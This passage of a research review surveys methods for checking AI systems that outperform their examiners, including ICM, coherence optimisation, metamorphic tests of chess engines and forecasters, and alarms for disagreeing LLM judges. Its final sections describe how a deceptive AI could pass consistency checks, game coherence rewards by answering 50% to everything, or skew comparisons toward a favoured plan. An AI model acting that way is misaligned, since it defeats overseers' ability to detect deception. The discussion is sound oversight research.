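The researchers call the sum *mutual predictability*. To calculate it, they leave out each label in turn and measure how probable it is under a pretrained model, given all the other labelled claims. The score is high if the model treats the labels as examples of a single concept. Simple rules identify the contradictions: two different answers to a maths problem can't both be right, and response A can't be better than response B if B is better than A. ICM doesn't check for longer cycles.

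Trying every possible labelling would take far too long, so ICM searches step by step:

1. It labels a few claims, typically eight, at random, and repairs any contradictions.
2. It picks another claim, preferring unlabelled ones that have a logical connection to claims already labelled. It can also return to a labelled claim and reconsider it.
3. It gives that claim whichever label the model thinks more likely in light of the others.
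4. If the new label contradicts an old one, it tries every consistent pair of labels for the two claims and uses the one with the highest score, if that improves on the current labels.
5. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls by Δ, it keeps the change with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T starts at 10 and shrinks as the search goes on.

Accepting some bad changes early helps the search escape from a poor starting point. A change that lowers the score by 10 has a 37% chance of being accepted at the first step, but only about a 0.04% chance by the thousandth.

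The repair in step 4 is necessary because the score barely penalises contradictions. Wen and colleagues start with α at 50, and their formula counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each order. A contradiction therefore lowers the score no more than a 4% fall in the probability of one label does. When they relied on the score alone, many contradictions remained.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. There are 16 ways to label them as true or false. The rule against contradictions leaves four, in which exactly one claim from each pair is true. Two of those treat honesty as more harmless in one pair and dishonesty as more harmless in the other, so each label is hard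 to predict from the others. That leaves the correct labelling and its reverse. Unlike the loss in contrast-consistent search, ICM can separate these, because the model has learned what "harmless" and "true" mean and assigns the correct labels a higher probability.

### How well it works

The table shows the percentage of test cases that models got right after training on different labels. The last column gives the best result from contrast-consistent search.

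| Task | Reference labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? | 78.1 | 75.1 | 77.0 | 67.0 |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 92.0 | 81.9 | 90.9 | 63.0 |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5 | 65.2 | 68.0 | 53.0 |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 80.5 | 77.0 | 79.7 | – |

The reference labels were the benchmark's own answers for the first, second and fourth tasks. For the third, they were individual annotators' judgments, and the test used majority votes among four people. ICM came within about a point of the benchmark labels and did better than the individual annotators.

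On the misconceptions task, ICM mostly found the truth, although a model could also consistently apply the concept of "what people commonly believe". Even when Wen and colleagues made all the starting labels wrong, accuracy with a smaller model fell only moderately. Memorised benchmark answers could explain part of this. Wen and colleagues couldn't inspect the training data to check, but they point out that the untrained models scored about 60% on this task when simply asked.

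The blog post task shows that coherent labels can still be inaccurate. Wen and colleagues hired five people to say which post in each pair a man had written. The annotators' labels were perfectly coherent, because choosing one post meant rejecting the other, but they were right only 60% of the time, compared with about 80% for the model trained on ICM's labels. ICM also requires exactly one post in each pair to be labeled as the man's, so that rule can't account for the difference. The model had picked up something about how men and women write that the annotators hadn't.

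ICM did no better than chance on a task that Wen and colleagues designed to be impossible. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, and asked for the better poem without revealing this rule. Many coherent labellings were possible, but the model's concept of a good poem did not favour the one based on the sun.

ICM has also helped to train assistants. Developers usually train a *reward model* on people's preferences, then use its scores to train the assistant. Anthropic first reported that with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a reward model trained on ICM's labels beat one trained on human labels. Wen and colleagues later reported more mixed results. With Claude 4 Sonnet and 5,000 comparisons, human labels produced the more accurate reward model on average. The assistants trained with the two reward models scored about equally overall, but the one trained without human labels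 was worse at maths and coding.

Those experiments used a faster version of ICM, which resolves a contradiction by keeping the label the model is most confident about and changing the others to fit. If the model is confidently wrong, this repair will spread the error.

### What the logical rules contribute

The rule against contradictions does very little to determine which labels are right. If ten pairs of responses are each presented in both orders, there are about a million ways to label the 20 claims, and 1,024 of them contain no contradictions. Reversing every label in one of these 1,024 gives another of them, so their average accuracy is 50%.

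Wen and colleagues tested the rules by removing them. Accuracy fell only moderately on the misconceptions task, but on the comparison of responses, the method almost always gave every claim the same label. Such labels are perfectly predictable but don't separate true claims from false ones. The rule for comparisons prevents this by requiring that one claim in each pair be true and the other false. Removing the rules often left the best achievable accuracy unchanged but made this failure more likely, and Wen and colleagues credit most of ICM's success to mutual predictability.

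Mutual predictability seems to produce unusually useful labels. When Wen and colleagues added random errors to correct labels until they were only as accurate as ICM's, models learned less from them than from ICM's. ICM's mistakes probably follow the model's own understanding of the task, so they disturb it less than random mistakes do.

*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) found the same thing on questions about values and opinions. It used ICM to infer how members of different groups would answer, and compared the results with real answers. On one set of questions, a model guided by ICM's labels was right 71.7% of the time, compared with 71.2% for a model guided by real ones. Labels that were as accurate as ICM's but less coherent did worse. Accuracy rose a lot for Turkey and Jordan, did not improve significantly for Nigeria and Russia, and fell for Brazil.

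This is useful for modeling a group's opinions, but it also supports Farquhar and colleagues' objection. Depending on the prompt, the same search can find true answers to factual questions or the opinions of a particular population. Both are coherent, and the procedure has no separate test for truth.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) argues that earlier tests of unsupervised elicitation methods used unrealistically tidy data. Its data sets included features more noticeable than truth, unequal numbers of true and false claims, or questions with no clear answer. The distracting features harmed every prompting and probing method tested, and the unequal numbers harmed some. The methods were also often overconfident on questions about values. Combining several predictors helped with some distractions but didn't solve the problem. The paper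 warns that such failures could go unnoticed in real use, where there are no correct answers to compare against.

### A theory of coherence optimization

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, try to explain why these methods work at all. They define the coherence of a set of answers a₁, …, aₙ as

log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ given a₁) + … + log₂ P(aₙ given all the earlier answers)

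Here P is the *prior*, the probabilities that a model assigns before the search begins. Qiu and colleagues assume that the order of the answers doesn't matter, which is only roughly true of language models. Under that assumption, coherence is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the whole set of answers. Its negative is the number of bits needed to encode the answers efficiently, so the most coherent set is the most compressible.

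ICM instead predicts each label from all the others, not just the earlier ones, which helps explain why it can collapse. Suppose a model assigns a 1% probability to the claims in a large batch all being true, and almost none to exactly one being false. Given the label "true" for all but one of the claims, it will predict "true" for the remaining one with near certainty. Mutual predictability is then close to its maximum, even though the model gave the full labelling only a 1% chance. Qiu and colleagues' measure would penalize the labelling for that low probability.

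Even with a perfect prior, the most coherent answers aren't always the most accurate. In an example from Qiu and colleagues, 30% of people have mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The others never use it and choose mustard or something else for burgers, and ketchup or something else for fries, with all four combinations equally common at 17.5%. Mayonnaise on both is the most probable combination, but mustard is a better guess for burgers alone and ketchup for fries alone, at 35% each. Choosing the most coherent pair instead of the best individual guesses raises the chance of getting both answers right from 17.5% to 30%, but lowers the expected share of correct answers from 35% to 30%.

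The main theorem is about a learner who has N examples with known answers and wants to answer many more questions. The learner chooses the set of answers with the highest accuracy on the examples, minus a penalty for long descriptions:

√[(−2 log₂ P(answers) + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N]

With probability 1 − δ, the accuracy of the chosen answers over all questions is at least a certain amount. The part of that guarantee that depends on the prior is approximately

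−√[2 / (N log₂(1/δ))] × KL(Q‖P)

where Q is the distribution that the correct answers come from, and KL(Q‖P) measures how badly the prior P approximates it. The guarantee is therefore strongest when the prior is as close as possible to Q. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained language model is the closest approximation available, since it has learned from the largest sample.

The theorem requires log₂(1/δ) to be much larger than the number of bits needed to describe the answers. If the answers take 100 bits, log₂(1/δ) might have to be 1,000. The guarantee then subtracts at least √(2,000/N) from the accuracy, where N is the number of known answers. The guaranteed accuracy can be above zero only if N is more than 2,000 and can reach 50% only if N is at least 8,000, but ICM is meant for situations with no known answers.

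Qiu and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Raising a guaranteed minimum doesn't necessarily give the best results in typical cases, and they haven't compared coherence with other penalties experimentally. They also only conjecture that maximising coherence alone is enough, without any known answers in the formula.

### What the prior supplies

On this theory, the information about truth comes from the prior. Qiu and colleagues use this to answer the objection that a conspiracy theory can also be coherent. They say that a pretrained model would give the conspiracy theory a low score because its training data contains so much that contradicts it. But they leave open whether the prior narrows the possibilities to a single answer. The prior is also trained to predict what people write, which is close to the truth on some subjects and far from it on others. An examiner can't measure KL(Q‖P)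 without samples of the correct answers.

One of Qiu and colleagues' experiments suggests that even a weak prior can help. GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to hard maths problems and, on request, convincing but incorrect ones. A judge with 0.6 billion parameters, far too weak to follow the mathematics, gave higher probabilities to the deceptive solutions when it read them one at a time. But seeing solutions alongside others on related problems improved its predictions more for the honest solutions than for the deceptive ones. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a false argument has to avoid certain truths, and so fits badly with other work on the same topic. They acknowledge that deceptive solutions written on request may be easier to detect than real deception.

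Another experiment compared kinds of prior by checking whether, among eight models, those with higher public ratings also gave more coherent answers. As the prior got larger, this relationship strengthened most when the prior was a model with only basic pretraining and least when it was a model trained to be an assistant. The ratings come from people's votes on which response they prefer, so they are a rough substitute for accuracy.

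### Rewarding coherence

A developer can also train a model directly for coherence. Andrews suggests using the arbitrage profit as a penalty during training, with a second model inventing new groups of questions likely to expose incoherence. The model would also be penalized for answering paraphrases of the same question differently. Andrews mentions a 2025 proposal by Lee and colleagues to give forecasting models an extra reward for consistency.

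Rewards for coherence can be easy to earn without becoming more accurate. If the penalty for forecasts of A and "not A" is the squared difference between their sum and 1, then forecasts of 0.7 and 0.5 incur a penalty of 0.04. Changing them to 0.6 and 0.4 removes the penalty, but so does changing them to 0.5 and 0.5, or to 0 and 1. A model that answers 50% to everything would pass seven of Paleka and colleagues' ten checks. The developer could add a reward for confidence, as Burns and colleagues did, but a model could then earn just as much by being certain of false answers.

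An extra reward for accuracy discourages the 50% strategy on questions with known outcomes. On other questions, only the reward for coherence applies, and a model that can tell the two kinds apart may learn to treat them differently. Andrews therefore presents the penalty as an addition to other training signals. There is little evidence that the penalty improves accuracy. When Yuan and colleagues trained a model to reconcile conflicting forecasts, the penalty for incoherence made the model much more coherent but no more accurate.

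Rewarding a system for passing a check also makes passing it less informative. If a system is usually right and its errors are independent, a ranking without cycles is a sign of accuracy. But if a developer rewards the system for avoiding cycles until it never produces one, it might have learned to work out the most likely order from everything it knows, or it might have learned to rank items alphabetically. Both methods earn the full reward, so an examiner can't tell from the absence of cycles which one the system uses.

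A model trained on its own answers can also get stuck on a narrow range of coherent but poor ones. This occasionally happened in Qiu and colleagues' experiments, where a model with one billion parameters repeatedly re-answered 100 maths problems, using only its other current answers as examples. It happened less often when half of the new answers were drawn from the original context. With this change, average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds, and from roughly 30% to 40% on separate problems. But accuracy typically peaked about halfway through a run, at an average of 45.9%, though some of the gap between peak and final accuracy comes from picking each run's luckiest round in hindsight. Answers also became unnatural after many rounds. Qiu and colleagues recommend stopping when accuracy or readability starts to fall, but a developer who can't measure accuracy won't know when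 it starts to fall.

Training can make a model more coherent without directly rewarding coherence. According to Andrews, a 2025 study by Chandak and colleagues found that training a model on the outcomes of past forecasts reduced its violations on Paleka and colleagues' consistency checks. Because a model trained this way has no incentive to game the checks, passing them is better evidence than it would be for a model trained to pass.

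## Testing systems that outperform their examiners

Software engineers had to test programs whose answers they couldn't verify long before AI systems began to outperform people. If a program returns a route through a large network as the shortest, a tester can confirm that the route exists but can't easily confirm that no other route is shorter. A *test oracle* is a way to tell whether a program's output is right, and many programs have no practical one.

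In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed making new tests out of old ones. Suppose a program calculates that the shortest route from x to y is 34 km. If every road runs both ways, the shortest route from y to x must also be 34 km, so the tester swaps the ends and runs the program again. The tester can also pick a place on the reported route and use the program to find the shortest distances from x to that place and from there to y, which must add up to 34 km.

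Chen and colleagues chose these tests to catch a common bug, in which a program updates the distances wrongly as the route grows. A program with this bug will probably make different errors when it starts from the other end. The tests would miss a program that doubled the length of every road, because its distances would still match in both directions and the parts of a route would still add up to the whole.

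The method takes little work because a tester has to write each rule only once. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) points out that a single rule can check millions of automatically generated cases without anyone supplying the correct answers, and that Meta, NASA and Google have used the method.

### Four checks on a chess engine

Chess engines play far better than any person, so nobody can reliably mark their judgments of single positions. But even a beginner can tell that some positions are equivalent. Fluri and colleagues used this to test Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that scores each position from −1 (the player to move will lose) to 1 (the player to move will win). They applied four checks:

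- *Forced moves:* if a player has only one legal move, making it can't change the expected result.
- *Board transformations:* if there are no pawns and nobody can castle, rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference.
- *Position mirroring:* if White and Black exchange set-ups, whoever takes over a set-up also takes over its chances.
- *Recommended moves:* making the move that the engine thinks best should barely change its evaluation.

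The last rule is only approximate, because uncertainty shrinks a little as a game goes on, so Fluri and colleagues disregarded small differences. For three of the checks, they used 400,000 middle-game positions from master-level games. Positions without pawns are rare in such games, so they randomly generated 200,000 for the board transformations. They applied seven transformations to each position and recorded the largest difference. The table shows how often the engine's evaluations differed by more than each amount.

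| Check | > 0.05 | > 0.1 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 | > 0.75 | > 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% | < 0.01% |
| Recommended moves | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% | < 0.01% |
| Forced moves | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | < 0.01% | < 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | < 0.01% | 0% | 0% |

If two equivalent positions get scores more than 0.5 apart, at least one score is wrong by more than 0.25. That happened in about 180 of the positions without pawns. The rows aren't directly comparable, because each of those positions had seven chances to produce a large difference. In one position from a master-level game, Leela put Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a move that let White force checkmate. After Black made that move, Leela put the chance at 0%.

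A program that only counted the pieces on each side would pass the transformation and mirroring checks, but it would play very badly. The checks find evaluations that depend on something irrelevant, such as the board's orientation, but they don't find misjudgments that are the same in every version of a position.

### Stronger engines and guided searches

Leela examined 400 possible continuations per position in these tests. When Fluri and colleagues raised this to 3,200, the share of recommended moves that changed the evaluation by more than 0.1 fell from 2.6% to 0.5%. Depending on the threshold, this eightfold increase in search reduced failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. If the trend continued, a hundredfold reduction in failures above 0.1 would take more than 300 times as much search.

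As failures become rarer, random sampling wastes more of the examiner's effort. Fluri and colleagues therefore tried a genetic algorithm. It starts with 1,000 random positions, keeps those whose evaluation changes most when the board is rotated 180 degrees, swaps pieces between them, makes small random changes and repeats. It found differences above 0.75 in 0.09% of 50,000 positions, compared with 0.01% for random sampling. This ninefold gain is imprecise, because 0.01% is only about five positions, and two reruns of the algorithm gave 0.2% and 0.08%. The algorithm also found fewer small failures than random sampling did. This kind of search can show how bad the failures can be, but not how often they occur in ordinary use.

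Engines that play about equally well can differ in consistency. Fluri and colleagues also tested two versions of another engine, Stockfish, after adjusting both to play about as well as Leela. The version with a neural network had transformation failures above 0.5 in 1.8% of positions, compared with 0.4% for the version with handwritten rules. The handwritten version needed about 50 times as much search to reach that strength, and when it was given the same amount of search as the neural network version, its failure rate rose to 6.9%.

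Later work on Stockfish also suggests that search is the main cause. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) report that Méndez and colleagues found deviations from every rule they tested, and that Martin and colleagues, replicating the study, found Stockfish much more consistent when it searched more deeply. For each position, the checks no longer found any difference beyond a certain depth. Deeper search can remove a chess engine's contradictions because it brings the engine closer to the true result. A system forecasting an election has no comparable way to work through every possibility.

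Hu and colleagues ran similar checks on six language models, which play chess much worse than engines do. They rotated 500 positions without pawns by 180 degrees, and no model's evaluations of the two versions were within the value of three pawns of each other more than 10.6% of the time. Many answers wrongly described the rotated position as illegal, often because one side supposedly had two kings.

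Except on the rotation check, the more consistent models were generally more accurate. The table gives average errors in hundredths of a pawn. The consistency column averages three checks: exchanging colours, reflecting the board, and replacing chess notation with a description in words. The accuracy column gives the average distance from Stockfish's evaluations.

| Model | Inconsistency | Distance from Stockfish |
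|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 149 | 362 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 152 | 330 |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 166 | 394 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 204 | 443 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 593 | 736 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 595 | 595 |

These averages leave out positions that a model declined to evaluate or scored as a forced checkmate, and some models did this much more often than others. Five of the six models also answered without step-by-step reasoning.

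### Forecasts and bail decisions

Fluri and colleagues also tested two 2023 OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, on questions about the future. Some questions were about a quantity that can only move in one direction, such as the men's 100 m world record in 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040. Others tested whether the models' answers followed Bayes' rule, which requires P(A given B) × P(B) to equal P(B given A) × P(A). The table shows how often each model broke a rule by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

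| Check | Sets of questions | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 175 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 104 | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| One-way change over time | 50 | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 51 | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 did much better on every check except Bayes' rule. Fluri and colleagues took this as a sign that complicated checks may keep finding errors as models improve. But they measured violations of Bayes' rule by the square root of the difference between the two products, so a difference of only 0.04 counted as a strong violation. That may account for much of the contrast with the other checks. Random variation explained less than a fifth of the strong paraphrase violations.

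Telling GPT-4 to consider the opposite question before answering cut its negation failures to 2.9%, but its paraphrase failures rose to 17.3%. Recent models are much more coherent, at least on Andrews and Sarkar's questions about stock returns.

In another experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether 1,560 criminal suspects should get bail. Fluri and colleagues made ten altered versions of each suspect, five with a worse criminal record and five with a better one. In 78 cases (5%), the model treated a suspect more favourably when the record was worse. Most of these involved a change to or from "undecided", and only ten were reversals between yes and no. Fluri and colleagues suggest that there were few contradictions because each case contained only a few facts, which makes it easy to apply a simple rule. Such a rule could still be unjust, even if the model applied it consistently.

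Their other legal test used a smaller model that predicted whether a court would find a human rights violation. Rewording a random fact in a case rarely changed the prediction, but rewording the fact the model weighted most flipped half of its "no violation" predictions. As in chess, targeting likely weaknesses revealed far more inconsistencies than random testing did.

### What the examiner still has to know

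An examiner can run these checks without playing chess well or forecasting elections, but must be sure that the rule holds for the questions asked. Fluri and colleagues first considered asking how likely each suspect was to reoffend. They chose to ask about bail instead because an extra crime could in principle lower the true chance of reoffending, whereas they thought it clearly illogical to grant bail because of a worse record. That is a moral judgment, and anyone who doubts it has less reason to treat contradictory bail decisions as errors.

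A small detail can also break an equivalence. For 223 of the 500 rotated positions that Hu and colleagues used, a player could still castle in the original position, which is impossible after the rotation. They kept only pairs that Stockfish scored almost equally, so they relied on a stronger player to confirm that the positions were close enough. Nobody can do this when the system being tested is the strongest available.

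Scientific models raise the same problem. In *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested neural networks that stand in for slow fluid simulations. One network predicted the next step of a flow around a cylinder with a median error of about 2%, but it badly violated mirror symmetry. Li and colleagues treat this result as a stress test rather than a proven fault because the conditions for exact symmetry held only approximately.

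Another physical rule is that incompressible fluid must flow into any small region at the same rate as it flows out. The reference simulation's own data didn't quite obey this rule on the computer's grid, so the researchers couldn't require a network to obey it exactly. They rejected the rule for air flowing around a wing because that air was compressible. They recommend using a rule only if its conditions hold and the permitted deviation from it is larger than the measurement error.

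Even a valid rule may be irrelevant to the faults that matter. The order in which a program numbers its grid points shouldn't affect the flow, and the cylinder network satisfied this rule almost perfectly. But when Li and colleagues planted ten faults in a network, the numbering check detected none of them.

*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) compared the results of such checks with known answers. Each test started with one question and added related ones.

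| | First answer right | First answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Check passed | About 52% | About 27% |
| Check failed | About 11% | About 10% |

The first answer was wrong in about 48% of the groups that failed and 34% of those that passed, and most of the wrong first answers were in groups that passed. Failing was therefore only a weak sign that the first answer was wrong. One reason is that the error could be in an answer to a related question.

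### Answers that can be checked directly

Examiners can check some answers directly even when they couldn't have produced them, so they don't need consistency checks for every task they can't do. Someone who can't solve a large set of equations can still substitute a proposed solution and see whether it works. In 2026, AI systems proved mathematical results that had been open for decades, and in many cases a proof checker such as Lean confirmed the proof. The checker tests whether every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps, so the check doesn't depend on how capable the system is or whether it has misled people before.

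A person still has to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means, because if it doesn't, Lean will confirm a proof of a different claim. *FormaRL* (2025) trains models to translate ordinary mathematics into Lean's language, and uses a language model to judge whether each translation matches the original. The judge did reasonably well on simpler problems, but on complex mathematics it accepted more wrong translations and rejected more correct ones.

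Once the statement is right, a single successful check establishes the result. Consistency checks can't establish that a forecast is correct, however many it passes, but most forecasts can eventually be compared with what happened. A judgment that one research plan is better than another may never be confirmed or refuted, because people usually carry out only one and can't see what the other would have achieved.

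### Disagreement between judges

If nobody can mark a system's work, a developer might ask other AI systems to judge it, but then somebody has to check the judges. Suppose two judges answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions and disagree on 40. Exactly one judge is wrong on each of those 40, so they made at least 40 errors between them. They can't both be more than 80% accurate, because then each would have made fewer than 20 errors. Both might be exactly 80% accurate, or one might be perfect and the other right only 60% of the time.

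*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) turns this reasoning into an alarm. The user sets a standard, such as "at least 50% accurate on every type of question". A program then checks, for every possible answer key, whether all the judges could meet the standard. If no key allows this, at least one judge must fall short.

The paper's example uses 25 comparisons between chatbots' answers. GPT-4 and a panel of people each decided whether the first answer was better, the second was better or the two tied. Corrada-Emmanuel concludes that no answer key would make both judges more than 50% accurate on all three types of verdict, but the published counts allow one. Disagreement between two judges can never rule out that one of them is perfect. If the panel's verdicts were the key, the panel would be perfect, and GPT-4 would be right on 3 of the 4 wins for the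 first answer, 10 of the 18 wins for the second and all 3 ties. Both judges did miss that standard when scored against human experts' votes, but their disagreements don't prove it.

When the alarm goes off, the proof that a judge is faulty holds even if the judges' errors are correlated, unlike the argument from agreeing witnesses. The proof doesn't identify the faulty judge, and it assumes the questions have right answers. Correlation makes the alarm less likely to go off, however. Two judges who are each right 60% of the time will disagree on about 48 of 100 yes-or-no questions if their errors are independent, but on none if they make the same mistakes.

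In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) found that consistent mistakes of this sort were common. They varied questions about finance in ten ways and tested models from two leading families. About 60% of wrong answers came from questions on which the model was highly consistent, and the pattern appeared in both families. They conclude that no method based on agreement alone can detect such errors.

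### Are lies harder to keep consistent?

Fluri and colleagues hope that consistency checks could also expose deliberate deception. They reason that a deceptive system has to make its false answers fit together, while an honest one only has to report what it believes. They offer this as an assumption, and none of their experiments involved a system that was trying to deceive.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, examines a similar hope. It describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond and predicts what a camera will show. A part of the system called the *reporter* answers people's questions. An honest reporter would translate what the system has worked out about the room. Another kind would give whatever answer a person watching the video would believe. Both give the same answers when people can see what is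 happening, so training on those cases can't separate them. But if a thief takes the diamond and makes the camera show a fake one, only the honest reporter reports that the real diamond is gone.

Comparing answers across cases might reveal the imitator. If two cases were almost identical, but the tampering was obvious in one and hidden in the other, it would report only the obvious tampering. Its answers might also show a suspicious statistical pattern. Suppose that plans with a certain feature lead to undetectable tampering 49% of the time and really protect the diamond 1% of the time. People don't understand the feature, and they consider tampering and real protection equally likely whenever the diamond looks safe. An imitator would then report tampering in about a quarter of cases and a safe diamond in another quarter, but almost never both. If the two reports were unrelated, as tampering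 and protection really are in this example, they would coincide in about 6% of cases.

Christiano and colleagues reply that a bad reporter could learn to "look consistent" by predicting which patterns would seem suspicious and adjusting its answers to remove them. They suspect that some such strategy always exists, because otherwise consistency checks alone would be enough to determine the truth. The strategy might also take little computation, since the reporter only has to satisfy checks that people can carry out. The amount would depend mostly on how people understand the world. Translating honestly could take more computation if the system's own understanding is much more complicated. Christiano and colleagues say this argument is far from conclusive, and think that some check might still make honesty much easier than cheating.

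A system can lie consistently about comparisons with almost no effort. If it wants people to choose research plan C, it can work out an honest score for every plan, raise C's score and answer every question from the altered list. Its answers will contain no cycles, and its graded comparisons will be consistent around every loop. Questioning copies of the system in separate sessions doesn't help much, because they can all apply the same rule without communicating, whereas human suspects who are kept apart find it hard to coordinate a story.

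A lie about a single event is harder to maintain if the event has many consequences. A system that denies the theft of the diamond may also have to give false answers about the door, the alarm and the thief's route. If the examiner can check some of these answers independently, they may expose the lie, but then they are using ground truth. If the examiner can't check any of them, the false account only has to agree with itself and with what the examiner already knows. Consistency checks are therefore most likely to catch a system that makes up each lie separately, and training a system to pass them could teach it to coordinate its lies.

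Christiano and colleagues are more interested in why a reporter's answers are consistent. An honest reporter's answers fit together because the system's model of the world already contains the right relationships, while an imitator has to search for an explanation that people will accept. Telling the two apart would require examining the computation inside the system, and they say they don't yet have a precise definition of a "reason" for consistency.
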